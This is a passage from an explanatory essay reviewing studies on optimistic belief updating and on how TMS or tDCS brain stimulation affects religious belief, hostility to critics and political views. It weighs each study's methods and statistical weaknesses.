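3. If she still thinks her odds are one sixth of the average, they are now 1 to 14, or a risk of about 7%.

She should therefore lower her estimate from 10% to 7%. The task would score this as a three-point move in the wrong direction after bad news, although she reasoned correctly.

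Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, pointing to two earlier studies that also asked people to estimate the average risk. When the researchers sorted the news by whether it was better or worse than that estimate, the bias remained, because few trials had been in the wrong category. When they compared 32 people's answers with those of a perfect Bayesian, people fell further short after bad news than after good news. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reports a similar result from 27 people. A Bayesian who started with their beliefs would have changed them more after bad news, but the participants changed theirs more after good news.

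The two sides also disagree about pleasant events. If people favour good news, they should respond more when they learn that a pleasant event is more likely than they thought than when they learn it is less likely. Shah's team found the reverse, which suggests that people may respond more to low numbers. Garrett and Sharot reply that most of the events in those experiments were rare, so people who guessed too high had more room to correct their guesses than people who guessed too low. They simulated participants who guessed at random and then revised their guesses by a random amount towards the true figure. With the figures from Shah's team, these participants seemed optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones, although the simulation had no built-in preference for good or bad news. With figures spread evenly around 50%, this false pattern mostly disappeared, and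 in a new experiment with such figures, real people favoured good news about both kinds of event.

Another test is to ask about events people don't care about, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported that people updated unequally even about neutral events, which a wish for good news can't explain. In Garrett and Sharot (2023), *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, 100 people showed no such asymmetry. The paper also reanalyses the earlier data and concludes that they don't support the claim either. That conclusion is too strong, because when all four earlier experiments are combined, one method of analysis gives a p-value of 0.001 and three others give 0.06 or 0.07, so there may have been a small asymmetry. In the new experiment, a quarter of the trials would have changed category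 if the researchers had sorted them by people's estimates of the average, so the sorting problem can be larger than it was in the two earlier studies.

The task can therefore make people look biased when they aren't, but the better-controlled studies still suggest that people use bad news about themselves somewhat less than they should. The criticism doesn't directly explain Sharot's stimulation result, because all three groups did the same task. But she and her colleagues didn't ask participants to estimate the average risk, so nobody can work out how much each person should have changed their estimates. If the ten people with stimulation on the left happened to have different beliefs about the average, their scores could differ from the others' without any difference in bias.

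We also can't be sure that the stimulation suppressed anything. *Stimulation success!?* reports an experiment in which TMS over two regions at the front of the right side of the brain was expected to make people worse at stopping an action they had already begun. Instead, people got better at it under every form of stimulation. Pulses meant to disrupt a brain region may sometimes improve how it works.

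### Belief in God and hostility to a critic

In *Neuromodulation of Group Prejudice and Religious Belief*, Holbrook, Izuma and colleagues (2016) targeted the posterior medial frontal cortex, which helps people notice conflicts and adjust to them. Earlier researchers had found that people conform less to majority opinion when this region is less active.

Nineteen students received TMS and 19 received a sham version that was too weak to have the same effect. All 38 wrote about their own death, which was supposed to make them hold their beliefs more tightly. They then read one essay praising the United States and one harshly criticising it, both supposedly by Latin American immigrants, and answered questions about religion. On eight-point scales, the stimulated group rated the critic 4.1, compared with 2.9 in the sham group. Their average agreement that God, angels and heaven exist was 3.1,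 compared with 4.5 in the sham group. They also agreed less that the devil, demons and hell exist, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The religious questions measured stated belief, and participants did not evaluate any argument against religion. The ratings of the critic mainly measured hostility, although two of the six questions were about whether participants agreed with the critic's views and thought them true. Holbrook and colleagues averaged all six, so we can't tell whether the stimulated students judged the criticism more favourably or just disliked the critic less.

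Real TMS can be uncomfortable and the sham version isn't, which might have affected the answers. The assignment wasn't fully random either, because four people who would have needed a stronger pulse than the machine could deliver went into the sham group.

In *Posterior medial frontal cortex and threat-enhanced religious belief* (2020), Holbrook, Iacoboni and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 students and fixed some of these problems. The comparison group now received real stimulation at another site, and half of the students wrote about their morning routine instead of death. The table shows average agreement with the statements about God, angels and heaven.

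| Topic of writing | Posterior medial frontal cortex | Control site |
|---|---|---|
| Own death | 4.32 | 5.59 |
| Morning routine | 4.39 | 4.54 |

Stimulation of the target region was again associated with weaker belief among students who wrote about death, but it made almost no difference among the others. The researchers think that the region acts as an alarm, and that stimulation stopped thoughts of death from strengthening people's faith. If so, stimulation didn't reduce anyone's ordinary religious belief. But the effect of stimulation didn't differ by a statistically significant amount between the two groups, so the evidence that the region acts as an alarm is weak.

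The effect on hostility didn't reappear. This time, the critic was a transfer student who attacked the university, and students may care less about their university than their country. The experiment also excluded atheists and very devout believers, who have the most invested in the question, so we don't know whether stimulation would affect them.

If the region helps people adjust to conflict, reducing its activity might not make Maria more open to opposing arguments. She might be less hostile to a gun owner who criticised her group, but also less likely to notice that a good study contradicts her.

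### Political beliefs

Chawke and Kanai (2016), in *Alteration of Political Belief by Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, tried to increase activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain by passing a weak, randomly varying electric current through the scalps of 20 British students. Another 16 students got a sham version that faded out after 20 seconds. Meanwhile, all the students watched a campaign video, about four minutes long, from either the Labour Party or the Conservative Party.

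The researchers expected stimulation to turn people against whichever party they saw in the video. Instead, stimulated students gave more conservative answers after either video. The researchers measured stated beliefs with 14 questions before the video and 14 different ones after it. Scores could range from 14 (most liberal) to 98 (most conservative).

| Group | Video | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
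| Stimulation | Labour | 43.8 | 58.4 |
| Stimulation | Conservative | 35.2 | 44.3 |
| Sham | Labour | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Sham | Conservative | 44.3 | 44.3 |

The stimulated students became about 12 points more conservative on average, and the sham group about one point. But the stimulated students had started out about seven points more liberal, so they ended up less than four points more conservative than the sham group, a small difference given how much scores varied within each group. If some of them had scored as unusually liberal the first time by chance, they would probably have scored as more conservative the second time even without stimulation.

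Chawke and Kanai suggest that the current may instead have made the students' answers more random, which would push them towards the middle of the scale. Nearly all of the students were liberal, so a move to the middle would look like a move to the right. To test this, someone would have to stimulate conservatives and see whether they moved left. The experimenter also knew who was getting real stimulation, and could have influenced the answers without meaning to.

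### Understanding other people's views

None of these researchers measured how well people can represent an opposing view. Chawke and Kanai came closest by testing how well students remembered the points in the video, but memory scores were unrelated to how much the students' politics changed. Remembering what a candidate said is also much easier than making a case that his supporters would recognise as their own.

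Other neuroscientists have used TMS to study how people work out what someone else thinks or feels. *Modulating functional and dysfunctional mentalizing by transcranial magnetic stimulation* reviews this work, including an experiment by Keuken and colleagues on the left inferior frontal gyrus, the region that Sharot's team stimulated. Participants read emotions from people's faces and worked out the beliefs and intentions of cartoon characters. Stimulation had no effect on how well they did. Researchers could test whether stimulation affects how well people understand opposing views by giving them real or sham stimulation before an Ideological Turing Test.
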